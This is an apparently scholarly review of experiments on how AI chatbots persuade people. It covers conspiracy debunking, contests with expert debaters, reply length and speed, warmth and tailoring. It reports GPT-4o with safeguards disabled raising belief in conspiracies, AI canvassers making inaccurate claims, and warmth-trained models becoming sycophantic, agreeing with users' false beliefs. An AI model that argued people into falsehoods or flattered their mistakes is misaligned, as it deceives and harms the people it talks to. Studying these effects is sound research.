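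An AI can also persuade people when it argues for something false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards disabled, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. This result concerns the truth of the conclusion, not of each claim, because a persuader can argue for a false theory using carefully selected true facts.

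Persuasion and inaccuracy do not always rise together. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion hardly changed. One possible reason accuracy dropped under the information instruction is that a model asked for a long list of facts runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

### Debunking without evidence

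While the levers study added an emphasis on facts to a persuader, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) started with a persuader that already relied on facts and removed one component at a time. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of the theory over three rounds, addressing the reasons they had given, and they rated the sentence again. The analysis covered 1,290 Americans whose first rating was 50 or higher, with an average of 82.

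| Version of the conversation | People | Average fall in belief (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 333 | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 127 | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 137 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
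| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Belief rated before the participant elaborates | 137 | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the last version, which left out evidence, differed reliably from standard debunking. An earlier abstract of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported that the effect disappeared in this condition, but in the November 2026 analysis it only shrank. The experiment had no group without debunking, so some of the 3.8-point drop may be ordinary drift. A second experiment by the same team, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, included such a group, whose ratings fell by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic. Subtracting 1.4 from both results leaves 9.5 points with evidence and 2.4 without it, or about a quarter of the effect.

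Besides facts, the instruction for this condition banned "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations, and/or reason-based persuasion strategies", which removed nearly all of the argument content. The model was still told to clearly express the view that the theory was false. It made 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

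Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the first message of each conversation for 16 persuasion techniques, then grouped the ratings into broader dimensions. Without evidence, the persuading model built as much rapport as it did in standard debunking, and it told more stories and used more analogies. In 91% of its first messages, it also asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Friendliness and emotional appeals without reasons persuaded people very little.

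The version that informed instead of persuading was rated about the same as standard debunking for facts and evidence but 1.4 standard deviations lower for rapport, and it reduced belief by just as much. Together with the results for the previous version, this is good evidence that argument content produced most of the debunking effect. Participants' own explanations support this, since those who changed their minds mostly credited tailored facts and logic.

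Delivery could still matter despite this evidence. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, which is over half of the standard effect. The interval for the informing version runs from 3.7 points less persuasion than standard debunking to 4.9 points more, so rapport could add a few points. The ban on reasoning may also have done harm. Someone who explains why they doubt the official account of September 11, and is told only that they are wrong and should think of the victims, might well feel lectured. In that case, the replies used in place of facts would account for some of the lost effect.

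Costello and colleagues also warn that the ban removed facts, sources and precision together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. They cite a similar result from politics. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) stopped AI canvassers from making factual claims in the Canadian and Polish elections, and the canvassers became much less persuasive. Some of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, and models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied.

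### More claims did not help everywhere

The version with short replies tests whether making fewer claims weakens persuasion. The model wrote about half as many words as in standard debunking (588 per conversation instead of 1,226) and made a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2). If the slope from the levers study applied, 8.5 fewer claims would have made the drop in belief about 2.6 points smaller. Instead, the drop was an estimated 2.7 points larger than in standard debunking, with an interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger, which excludes the predicted result.

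The comparison is only approximate because the two studies counted claims with different software and the short replies also contained less rapport. But there is little reason to expect a claim to be worth 0.30 points on every topic and at every length. After 17 relevant facts, an 18th may add nothing. Or the short replies may have kept only the few claims that answered the participant's own reasons. In the second experiment, a single tailored message from GPT-5.2 achieved an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, which would fit that second explanation.

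The difference may also lie in how much people cared. Volunteers in the levers study discussed an issue that software had picked for them, while those in *Just the Facts* defended a theory they had chosen themselves. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, about an exam that would or would not affect them. The number of arguments mattered more to students whom the exam would not affect, while the quality of the arguments mattered more to those who would have to take it. If the same holds for chatbots, a long list of claims should help most on issues that people have barely thought about, and a few good answers should be enough on issues they know well.

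Neither AI study can test whether people respond to the number of claims or to their quality, because neither varied the two separately. An experimenter could do so by adding true but irrelevant claims to some conversations. If people respond to the reasons themselves, the extra claims should have no effect on how persuasive the conversations are, or make them less persuasive. The extra claims should increase persuasion if people take a long list as a sign of a strong case, especially when they have little at stake.

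### Number, accuracy and quality

The number of claims, their accuracy and the quality of the argument can vary separately, but they are easy to confuse because a well-informed persuader often does well on all three. In the speed-limit example, a chatbot could say that the town centre has four bus routes, that the high street is 600 metres long and that the council meets on Tuesdays. All three claims are accurate, but none is a reason to support the limit. The chatbot could also invent the claim that every town with a 20-mile-per-hour limit has halved its road deaths, which would be an excellent reason if it were true. Or it could say that traffic in the centre already averages 17 miles per hour at busy times. If that is accurate, this single claim answers the objection that the limit would slow everyone down.

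Claim counts measure only the first of these properties, and they include a lot of filler. When Costello and colleagues sorted the claims in their first experiment by type, 47% were specific empirical claims and 24% were statements that settle nothing, such as the observation that federalism divides power between national and state governments. Two persuaders who make 20 claims each could therefore differ greatly in how much evidence they offer.

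Accuracy doesn't measure argument quality either. A fact-checker scores each claim separately, so an argument can score perfectly while relying on an unrepresentative example, confusing correlation with causation or omitting the strongest opposing evidence. An argument with one wrong date may still be good. Testing whether AI persuades through good reasoning therefore requires a measure of quality, and persuasion researchers have never quite agreed on one.

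### What makes an argument strong

Psychologists usually choose strong arguments as Petty and colleagues did in 1981, by pretesting which ones produce favourable thoughts. The communication scholars Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson objected in the 1990s that this defines a strong argument by its effect. If "strong" means "tends to produce favourable thoughts", the finding that strong arguments persuade people who think about them is close to true by definition. Defining strength this way also doesn't help anyone write a strong argument, because it doesn't identify which features make an argument strong.

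The objection is less serious for the original experiments than it might seem, because Petty and Cacioppo used argument quality mainly to detect how hard people were thinking. For that, they needed only two sets of arguments that a careful reader would react to differently. Their finding that the difference in reactions grows when an issue affects the listener is not true by definition, because the pretest could not have guaranteed it.

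It is a serious problem for claims about AI, though. Suppose a developer identifies better arguments by seeing which ones persuade a test group, then reports that its model persuades people because it gives better arguments. That explanation is empty, because a flattering or frightening message that worked would also count as a better argument. The reward model in the levers study has this limitation because it learned from changes in opinion. A high score indicates that a reply is likely to persuade, but can't show that the reply contains a good reason.

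An independent measure of argument quality would have to grade arguments on features that someone can check without knowing who was persuaded. For an empirical question, these might include whether the premises are true, whether they bear on the conclusion, how well the cited research supports them and whether the argument deals with the main objection. The graders would need to know the subject and agree reasonably well on their scores. They should grade the arguments with the persuader's tone removed, because a confident style could raise those scores. Without such a measure, researchers cannot test whether better arguments persuade more. Arguments about policy are harder to grade when they depend on values, since reasonable experts may disagree about whether convenience for drivers matters much.

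### Attempts to measure quality independently

For example, *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varies the evidence for health claims in four steps, from a small uncontrolled pilot study to a randomized trial at several sites. It separately varies the authority of the source in four steps, from an anonymous online comment to an international health body. Research methodology determines which evidence is better, so ranking it doesn't require testing what persuades an audience. However, the persuasion target is a language model, which gives its opinion on a seven-point scale before and after the attempt. People may not know or care how a pilot study differs from a large trial, and the experiment doesn't test whether they do.

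Grading every argument by hand is expensive, so researchers would like a language model to do it. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with pairs of arguments. A judge decides which argument in each pair is better, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns many such decisions into a ranking. It gives each argument a quality score q and assumes that

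probability that A beats B = q(A) / (q(A) + q(B)).

An argument with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 in three comparisons out of four. Rankings from the best language model correlated only moderately with rankings from human crowd workers, at 0.33 to 0.48 depending on the type of correlation. The human rankings are also an imperfect standard, because crowd workers can mistake a fluent argument for a sound one, even though judging which of two arguments is better is a different task from being persuaded by one.

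Language models also have trouble with the distinction psychologists have drawn between strong and weak arguments. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), several models read arguments that an earlier study with people had classed as strong or weak. A few models partly reproduced the expected pattern on one topic, and only one did on the other. The models may judge arguments badly, or "strong" in the original study may have reflected what a particular audience found convincing.

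Expert judgement is probably the best available standard for argument quality, and law is a natural field for applying it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) compares human experts' rankings of legal arguments with how well the arguments sway language models acting as judges. The results suggest that substantive quality matters as well as rhetorical skill, but the effect was statistically significant in fewer than a third of the judge set-ups. As with the health claims, the audience was made up of models rather than people.

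The missing experiment would have people talk to a chatbot whose arguments differ in independently graded quality. Researchers could fix the number of claims at, say, eight, and randomize both the quality of the supporting evidence (graded good or poor by experts) and the tone (warm or neutral). As a third factor, they could randomize whether one true claim is replaced with a false one that looks equally strong, and correct the false claim afterwards. This would test the effect of falsehood far more directly than telling a model to fabricate. If opinions vary as much as they did in the flood-barrier trial, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point main effect would require about 4,500 people, roughly a tenth of the number in the levers study.

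## Speed and message length

A chatbot can write several hundred words in the time a person needs to type a greeting, so it can fit far more claims into one conversation. Throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time, affects delivery as well as content because a long, instant reply makes its own impression. The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 contest between AI and expert humans, in which Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI to human speed.

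### The contest with expert humans

In Study 1, persuadees discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text with either a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes. The AI models were told to put information first, the strategy that had worked best in the levers study.

The human persuaders came from four groups. Random laypeople were ordinary crowd workers, and selected laypeople were top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Study 3 added canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

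| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies. The most persuasive person's estimated effect was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average.

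The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Over seven replies, that is roughly 380 words from a debater and 2,060 from the AI.

Study 2 tested two ways of closing the gap, one of which was coaching the human debaters. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

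### Holding the AI to human speed

The other approach was to constrain the AI. For each reply, the software drew a delay from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 92 seconds and its extremes cut off. Length was harder to control, because a model asked for 51 words rarely writes exactly 51. The researchers put a word target in the prompt and adjusted it daily to make up for earlier misses.

Let E be the average length they wanted, M the average so far, p the share of the data already collected, and ℓ the target for the remaining messages. The formula chooses ℓ so that the final average will come out at E:

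p × M + (1 − p) × ℓ = E, which gives ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p).

Suppose the goal is 51 words, and the AI has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the data. The new target is

ℓ = (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 27 / 0.6 = 45 words.

If the model then writes 45 words per message, the overall average will be 51. If it overshoots again, later corrections have to be larger because fewer messages remain. For example, if the average is 57 words after 80% of the data, the target for the remaining messages would have to be 27. People who took part late could therefore have talked to a terser chatbot than people who took part early, even though the analysis treats them as one group.

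The constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, very close to the debaters' figures. The constraint reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). The difference between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favor to 1.6 points in the AI's.

### Does the volume of information explain the lead?

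Hackenburg and colleagues think high throughput helps because it lets the AI make more claims. Under the constraint, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. If the lost claims were what mattered, people should have noticed a drop in the AI's informativeness more than any change in its manner.

The ratings broadly fit this prediction. On 100-point scales, persuadees rated the constrained AI's arguments about 11.8 points weaker and said they had learned about 11.8 points less. They felt 6.8 points less understood and reported 6.4 points less enjoyment. They also found the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like.

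These ratings have the same weakness as those in the fundraising experiment, since people may rate the arguments lower because they were less persuaded. The constraint mainly made the AI seem less informative, but it also changed the relationship, with feeling understood falling by nearly 7 points, which is large enough to matter.

The AI's advantage was also larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This supports the information account, because new facts should have the most effect on people who know few already. However, the same people may also be the most likely to take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case.

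Across 13 human and AI conditions, a line fitted to the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The line was fitted on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of claims adds the same number of points. Both this fit and the result of the constraint suggest diminishing returns. At the levers study's 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2.

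For accurate claims alone, the R² was 0.75. But there were only 13 averages, and a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the higher figure at roughly 0.67 to 0.97, which includes 0.75. The difference is therefore only modest evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. As with the slope in the levers study, other factors may rise with the number of claims, in this case preparation, skill and message length. When Hackenburg and colleagues entered the number of claims and the number of words in the same model, claims had the stronger association, which is some evidence against length alone explaining the result.

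The debaters' own claim counts provide a further check. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the debaters went from about 3.0 claims to about 4.6. A line from the uncoached debaters (3.0 claims and 8.3 points) to the unconstrained AI (37 claims and 13.9 points) rises by about 1.5 points each time the number of claims doubles. On that line, coaching should add 1.0 point, which matches the study's estimate.

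But the constrained AI made 12 claims, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, at nearly the same length and speed. The same line predicts that the AI should have beaten them by about 2.1 points. Instead they tied, and the upper end of the interval is an AI lead of only 1.6 points.

The study's own regression shows a similar anomaly. Humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than an AI that made the same number of claims when the constrained AI was left out, but 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included (interval −0.1 to 3.0). The debaters may have chosen better claims, explained them more fully or responded more closely to what the other person had said. The number of claims probably accounts for much of the AI's lead, but claims from different persuaders do not seem to be equally persuasive.

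### What else changed under the constraint

The constraint changed length and delay together, so the experiment filled only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Reply in under a second | Reply after about 92 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| About 294 words | Unconstrained AI | Not tested |
| About 55 words | Not tested | Constrained AI |

The 4.2-point loss therefore can't be attributed to length or delay alone. Over seven replies, a persuadee would spend almost 11 minutes waiting for the constrained AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to argue back, although the follow-up results described earlier count somewhat against this.

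The result may also apply only to persuaders that rely on information. Every AI in these studies was instructed to lead with facts, and a 55-word limit leaves too little room for that strategy. An AI that worked by building a relationship might lose less, since "I can see why that worries you" is only seven words long, but the studies did not test one.

The human conversations offer only indirect evidence on this. In 71% of them, persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI. However, the persuaders chose and described their own approach, and they were typing to strangers. A warm chatbot that replied instantly could do better or worse than they did.

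### Changing length with less else

Message length often correlates with persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports another contest in which the AI's messages were substantially longer than those of its human rivals. *ARGUS* (2026) shows that longer comments in online debates are more likely to change someone's mind, even after adjusting for storytelling and for who wrote them. Neither study randomized length, so the correlation may partly reflect that people with more good reasons usually write more.

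Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied message length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across three versions of an experiment, 179 people judged how likely an AI's answers to test questions were to be correct. The explanations came in three lengths: a long version with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model; a short version of 24 to 34 words; and a statement of about 9 words that gave only the answer and how sure the AI was. Each length appeared with each level of expressed certainty.

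People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One way to measure this ability is to pick a correct and an incorrect answer at random and see how often a person rates the correct one higher. Guessing would score 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

This is the clearest sign that length can influence people for reasons other than the quality of the information. But the long explanations also contained more reasoning. The outcome was confidence in an answer to a test question, and opinions on policy may respond differently. In *Just the Facts*, for instance, shorter replies did not detectably weaken the debunking.

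An experimenter could isolate the effect of length by adding text that contains no argument. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) uses this control in tests of AI models that answer questions about pictures. Neutral paragraphs as long as the persuasive ones left the models' accuracy close to 100%, while a single paragraph of persuasive misinformation reduced it much more.

In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), AI persuaders with a higher length limit changed other models' answers more often. They could use the extra space for more arguments, so without a control for content it is harder to tell whether length itself had an effect. A model's reaction to padding is also a poor guide to a person's, because people get bored and skim.

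### Changing delay with less else

If speed itself made the AI persuasive, a delay should make similar answers less impressive. The evidence is mixed, and some of it suggests the opposite. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each reply from GPT-4o. After that, the text appeared at the same rate for everyone. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many took the delay to mean that the AI was deliberating, although some who waited a long time became frustrated or doubted its reliability.

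In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), slower replies had the opposite effect, reducing people's trust and willingness to continue. The setting may explain the difference. A pause before advice on a written task can look like thought, but when a virtual character pauses mid-conversation, it is more likely to feel awkward.

A much larger natural experiment shows that the way text appears can matter even when the words are identical. On the French government's website compar:IA, visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer to a repeated question, using a random draw to determine when. Replays typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, while new answers to the same set of questions took 4.3 seconds and appeared as the model generated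 them.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 stored answers that had received votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. Excluding ties, these answers won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the instant version superficial and incorrect. Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a second answer still appearing beside it, but instant answers received fewer approving reactions even when both answers appeared all at once.

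Among answers that appeared gradually on screen, slower ones had no detectable advantage. In 324,029 conversations, Chen and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. But each doubling made visitors 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question. If people in the expert contest reacted similarly, they may have ended their conversations with the constrained AI early and so seen fewer claims.

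These results make it less likely that speed itself impressed people in the contest. If anything, people seem to see instant text as less carefully made. The AI's advantage more probably came from message length and the claims it makes room for. This inference is uncertain because a 20-second wait is far shorter than a 92-second one, and none of these delay experiments measured attitude change. Delay might also work by giving people time to argue back, which ratings of an answer's quality would not detect.

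A trial with all four combinations of length and delay could settle much of this. The contest's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 21 points. With 1,400 conversations per group, about as many as the constrained AI had, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 1.6 points from either factor. If length and delay together account for the 4.2-point loss without interacting, at least one must account for 2.1 points or more. A fifth group could receive quick 55-word replies padded with neutral text to 294 words, to test whether a longer message persuades people without additional reasons.

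## Warmth, rapport and personal tailoring

Warmth should be easier than length to study on its own, because a greeting or compliment needn't add any argument, while a longer reply nearly always does. The flood-barrier trial comes closest to isolating warmth, since every participant's assistant had the same counterarguments, but its main result is easy to misread.

### The flood-barrier trial

The 407 participants, all from the United Kingdom, read about a fictional city called Harborview that plans to build an automatic flood barrier. A panel of experts describes the project's risks and recommends a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered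 both questions again. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by the fall in confidence.

| Average fall in confidence (points) | Neutral tone | Warm tone | Difference made by warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tailored | 11.5 | 4.0 | −7.5 |
| Tailored | 4.4 | 8.2 | +3.8 |

The neutral, untailored assistant persuaded people most. All four groups received the counterarguments, so part of the 11.5 points may be ordinary drift. But drift should affect the groups equally, so it can't explain the differences between them.

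Yazan and colleagues also fitted a model that adjusts for trust, personality and experience with AI. Let W be 1 for a warm assistant and 0 for a neutral one, and let T be 1 for a tailored assistant and 0 for an untailored one. The estimates are

fall in confidence = baseline − 7.16 W − 7.06 T + 11.25 (W × T).

The coefficient of −7.16 is the effect of warmth only when there is no tailoring (T = 0). With tailoring, warmth changes the result by −7.16 + 11.25 = +4.09 points. The average of the two effects is (−7.16 + 4.09) / 2, or about −1.5 points. By the same arithmetic, tailoring changes the result by −7.06 points with a neutral tone, +4.19 with a warm one and −1.4 on average.

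The trial therefore does not show that warmth reduces persuasion overall. In a simpler model that leaves out trust, which participants rated only after the chat, warmth's average effect was −1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 2.8. That range is compatible with a moderate reduction in persuasion, no effect or a slight increase.

The interaction is also uncertain, with an interval from 2.3 to 21.1 points in the simpler model. If the true effects equaled the first model's estimates, a repeat trial of the same size would have about a two-thirds chance of finding a significant interaction, and only slightly better than an even chance of finding a significant effect of warmth without tailoring. Estimates that narrowly reach significance in a trial of this size also tend to be too large.

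Yazan and colleagues suggest several explanations for the crossover, if it is real, but they tested none of them. Praise and personal references may have looked like salesmanship. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, as earlier research found in formal settings. Tailored answers also added analogies unrelated to the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. But if each cue were simply harmful, the assistant with both should have done worst, and it did better than either assistant with only one.

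Length doesn't explain the pattern either, because tailoring lengthened the answers equally in both tones but lowered persuasion only in the neutral one. The interaction between warmth and tailoring remained significant after adjustment for length and readability, but their separate effects did not. The most promising explanation may be that mentioning someone's hobby seems natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a formal one. The trial didn't include a truly cold assistant, so it provides no direct evidence of how persuasive one would have been.

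Participants' decisions about the budget did not follow the same pattern. Of the 291 people who had approved it at first, 57% rejected it after the chat (57.0% with a warm assistant and 57.1% with a neutral one), while 9.5% of those who had rejected it changed to approval. With about 145 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between the warm and neutral assistants is roughly ±11 percentage points, so the near-tie does not rule out a modest effect of warmth. A shift of a few points in confidence may also be too small to reverse a yes-or-no decision.

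Neither cue detectably changed trust. Yazan and colleagues distinguished competent trust, the belief that the assistant is honest and unbiased, from emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on it. Each extra point of competent trust on a 7-point scale went with a shift 3.5 points larger. Among people with equal competent trust, each extra point of emotional trust went with a shift 2.9 points smaller. Someone who scored a point higher on both would therefore have shifted only about half a point further.

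### Rapport and enjoyment

An experiment with human persuaders separates rapport from content even more directly. In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) had professional canvassers hold ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. They independently randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment.

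The story reduced prejudice and changed attitudes to policy, and both effects lasted at least five weeks. The story persuaded people just as well without good listening. A weak manipulation can't explain this, because good listening clearly improved people's opinion of the canvasser, as intended. It also made them think more about the subject. The result fits the levers study, where the deep canvassing instruction performed poorly, though a chatbot told to draw people out listens rather differently from a human canvasser.

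AI conversations show a similar gap between liking and persuasion. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tried to move people towards the middle of a 7-point scale. In the first of two trials, 811 Americans discussed support for Ukraine with GPT-4o. One version argued for a moderate position, while the control version made people feel validated in their existing opinion. People enjoyed and trusted the arguing version less, but it moved them 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control did.

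For the second trial, on immigration, Walter prepared a list of ten arguments and presented them in three ways. About 280 people chatted with GPT-4o, a similar number chatted with a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them, and the rest read the list. The AI chat was the most enjoyable and the best at addressing people's individual concerns, but it was not detectably more persuasive than the other two formats, and reading the list produced the largest average shift.

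The list of arguments offered no rapport, but it also differed from the AI chats in content, so this result does not establish that rapport is unnecessary. Readers saw all ten arguments, while a typical chat covered four. A pleasant conversation may have made up for the other six.

Walter then compared people's ratings of the experience with how far they had moved. Those who reported learning something new, reinterpreting something they already knew or trusting the source had moved further towards the middle. Once the analysis included these three ratings, enjoyment no longer predicted movement (p = 0.449), and feeling that the source had addressed their concerns narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). These are correlations between ratings and opinions that people gave after the treatment, and they are not entirely stable, since in another regression in the same paper, people who reported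 more learning ended up further from the middle.

A fundraising trial shows that correlations with trust can mislead. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people from Britain and the European Union spend three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational reasoning. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

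Donations did not differ significantly across the eight chatbot personalities (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots put people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and competent, yet they received slightly larger donations, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). But across all participants, each additional point of trust was associated with a €0.97 larger donation. If trust were the main cause of giving, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised less. Perhaps people who are inclined to give also tend to rate a fundraiser generously.

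The trial does not isolate the effect of tone well, because the chatbots' personalities also changed what they said. Genç and colleagues told rational chatbots to use statistics and emotional ones to tell personal stories. Pessimistic chatbots talked about loss and death and never mentioned hope, while optimistic ones described successes. Some combinations of traits were also hard to recognize. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified the chatbot's attitude and 74% its style of reasoning, but only 59% could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive, and this fell to about 24% for chatbots that were both optimistic and submissive. The trial's failure to find an effect of authority is therefore uninformative.

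These experiments, along with the debunking version that built much less rapport and worked just as well, suggest that people can like a persuader more without being more persuaded. But they all involve short conversations with a stranger. A person who returns to the same chatbot for weeks might respond to its warmth differently.

### Personal tailoring

Tailoring can change delivery, content or both. The flood-barrier assistant would give a nurse and an accountant the same arguments with different analogies. The debunking chatbot answered each person's own reasons, so two believers in the same theory could get different arguments. If tailoring the content persuades people, that may simply be because arguments are better when they are relevant to the person.

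Two studies that Yazan and colleagues cite fit this division. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) matched an AI's explanations to the criteria people used for their own decisions, and agreement with its advice rose in two of three tasks. Basoah and colleagues (2025) had language models write in the dialect of the user's social group, which changes only the style, and users relied on the models less.

In the levers study, the largest test, personalization added only 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, about a fifth of what the information instruction added. Both groups in that comparison chatted live, so a model without personal details could still respond to whatever the person wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the extra details add to an ordinary conversation, not the difference between a conversation and a message that doesn't respond to the person.

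The flood-barrier trial neither supports nor contradicts an effect as small as 0.43 points, because its interval for tailoring's average effect runs from −6.4 to 2.9 points.

Other studies have found larger effects of personalization. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 with access to personal information was more persuasive than human opponents. According to Yazan and colleagues, tailoring in that experiment worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones. Opinion strength doesn't easily explain the contrast with the levers study, because software picked the issue there and many people probably had no strong opinion on it. The results may differ because of which details the models received and how they used them. Teeny and Matz (2024) argue that matching a message to someone's age or job should do little unless that trait matters to the person, and that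 personality or moral values may be better targets.

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues give reason not to rely on transcripts to identify effective techniques. After three experiments, an analysis identified personalization as the AI's most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group without personalized answers, and the difference between personalized and non-personalized answers was not significant. Yazan and colleagues make a related point about the first debunking study by Costello and colleagues, which credited personalization even though every conversation with the debunking AI was personalized. Such a study can show that the conversations work as a whole, but measuring what personalization contributes requires a comparison group without it.

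### How warmth can change the content

Developers usually make a chatbot warm by training or instructing it to be warm and letting it write its own replies, but this may also change what it claims. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while preserving its meaning. They then trained each model further on the warm replies (fine-tuning).

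The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average across tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the question came with an expression of sadness.

The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they agreed more often with users' mistakes. For example, if a user asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London, a sycophantic model agrees. When users stated false beliefs like this, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models.

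Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm replies were about 16% shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point gap only to 7.0. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not damaged them generally. In the most important check, three models were trained on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, cold training should have caused them too, but these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

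In an October 2026 reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue that the earlier study needed a comparison with models trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and fine-tuned three models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on three tests that both teams used, averaged over the three models.

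| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 64 | 59 | 59 |

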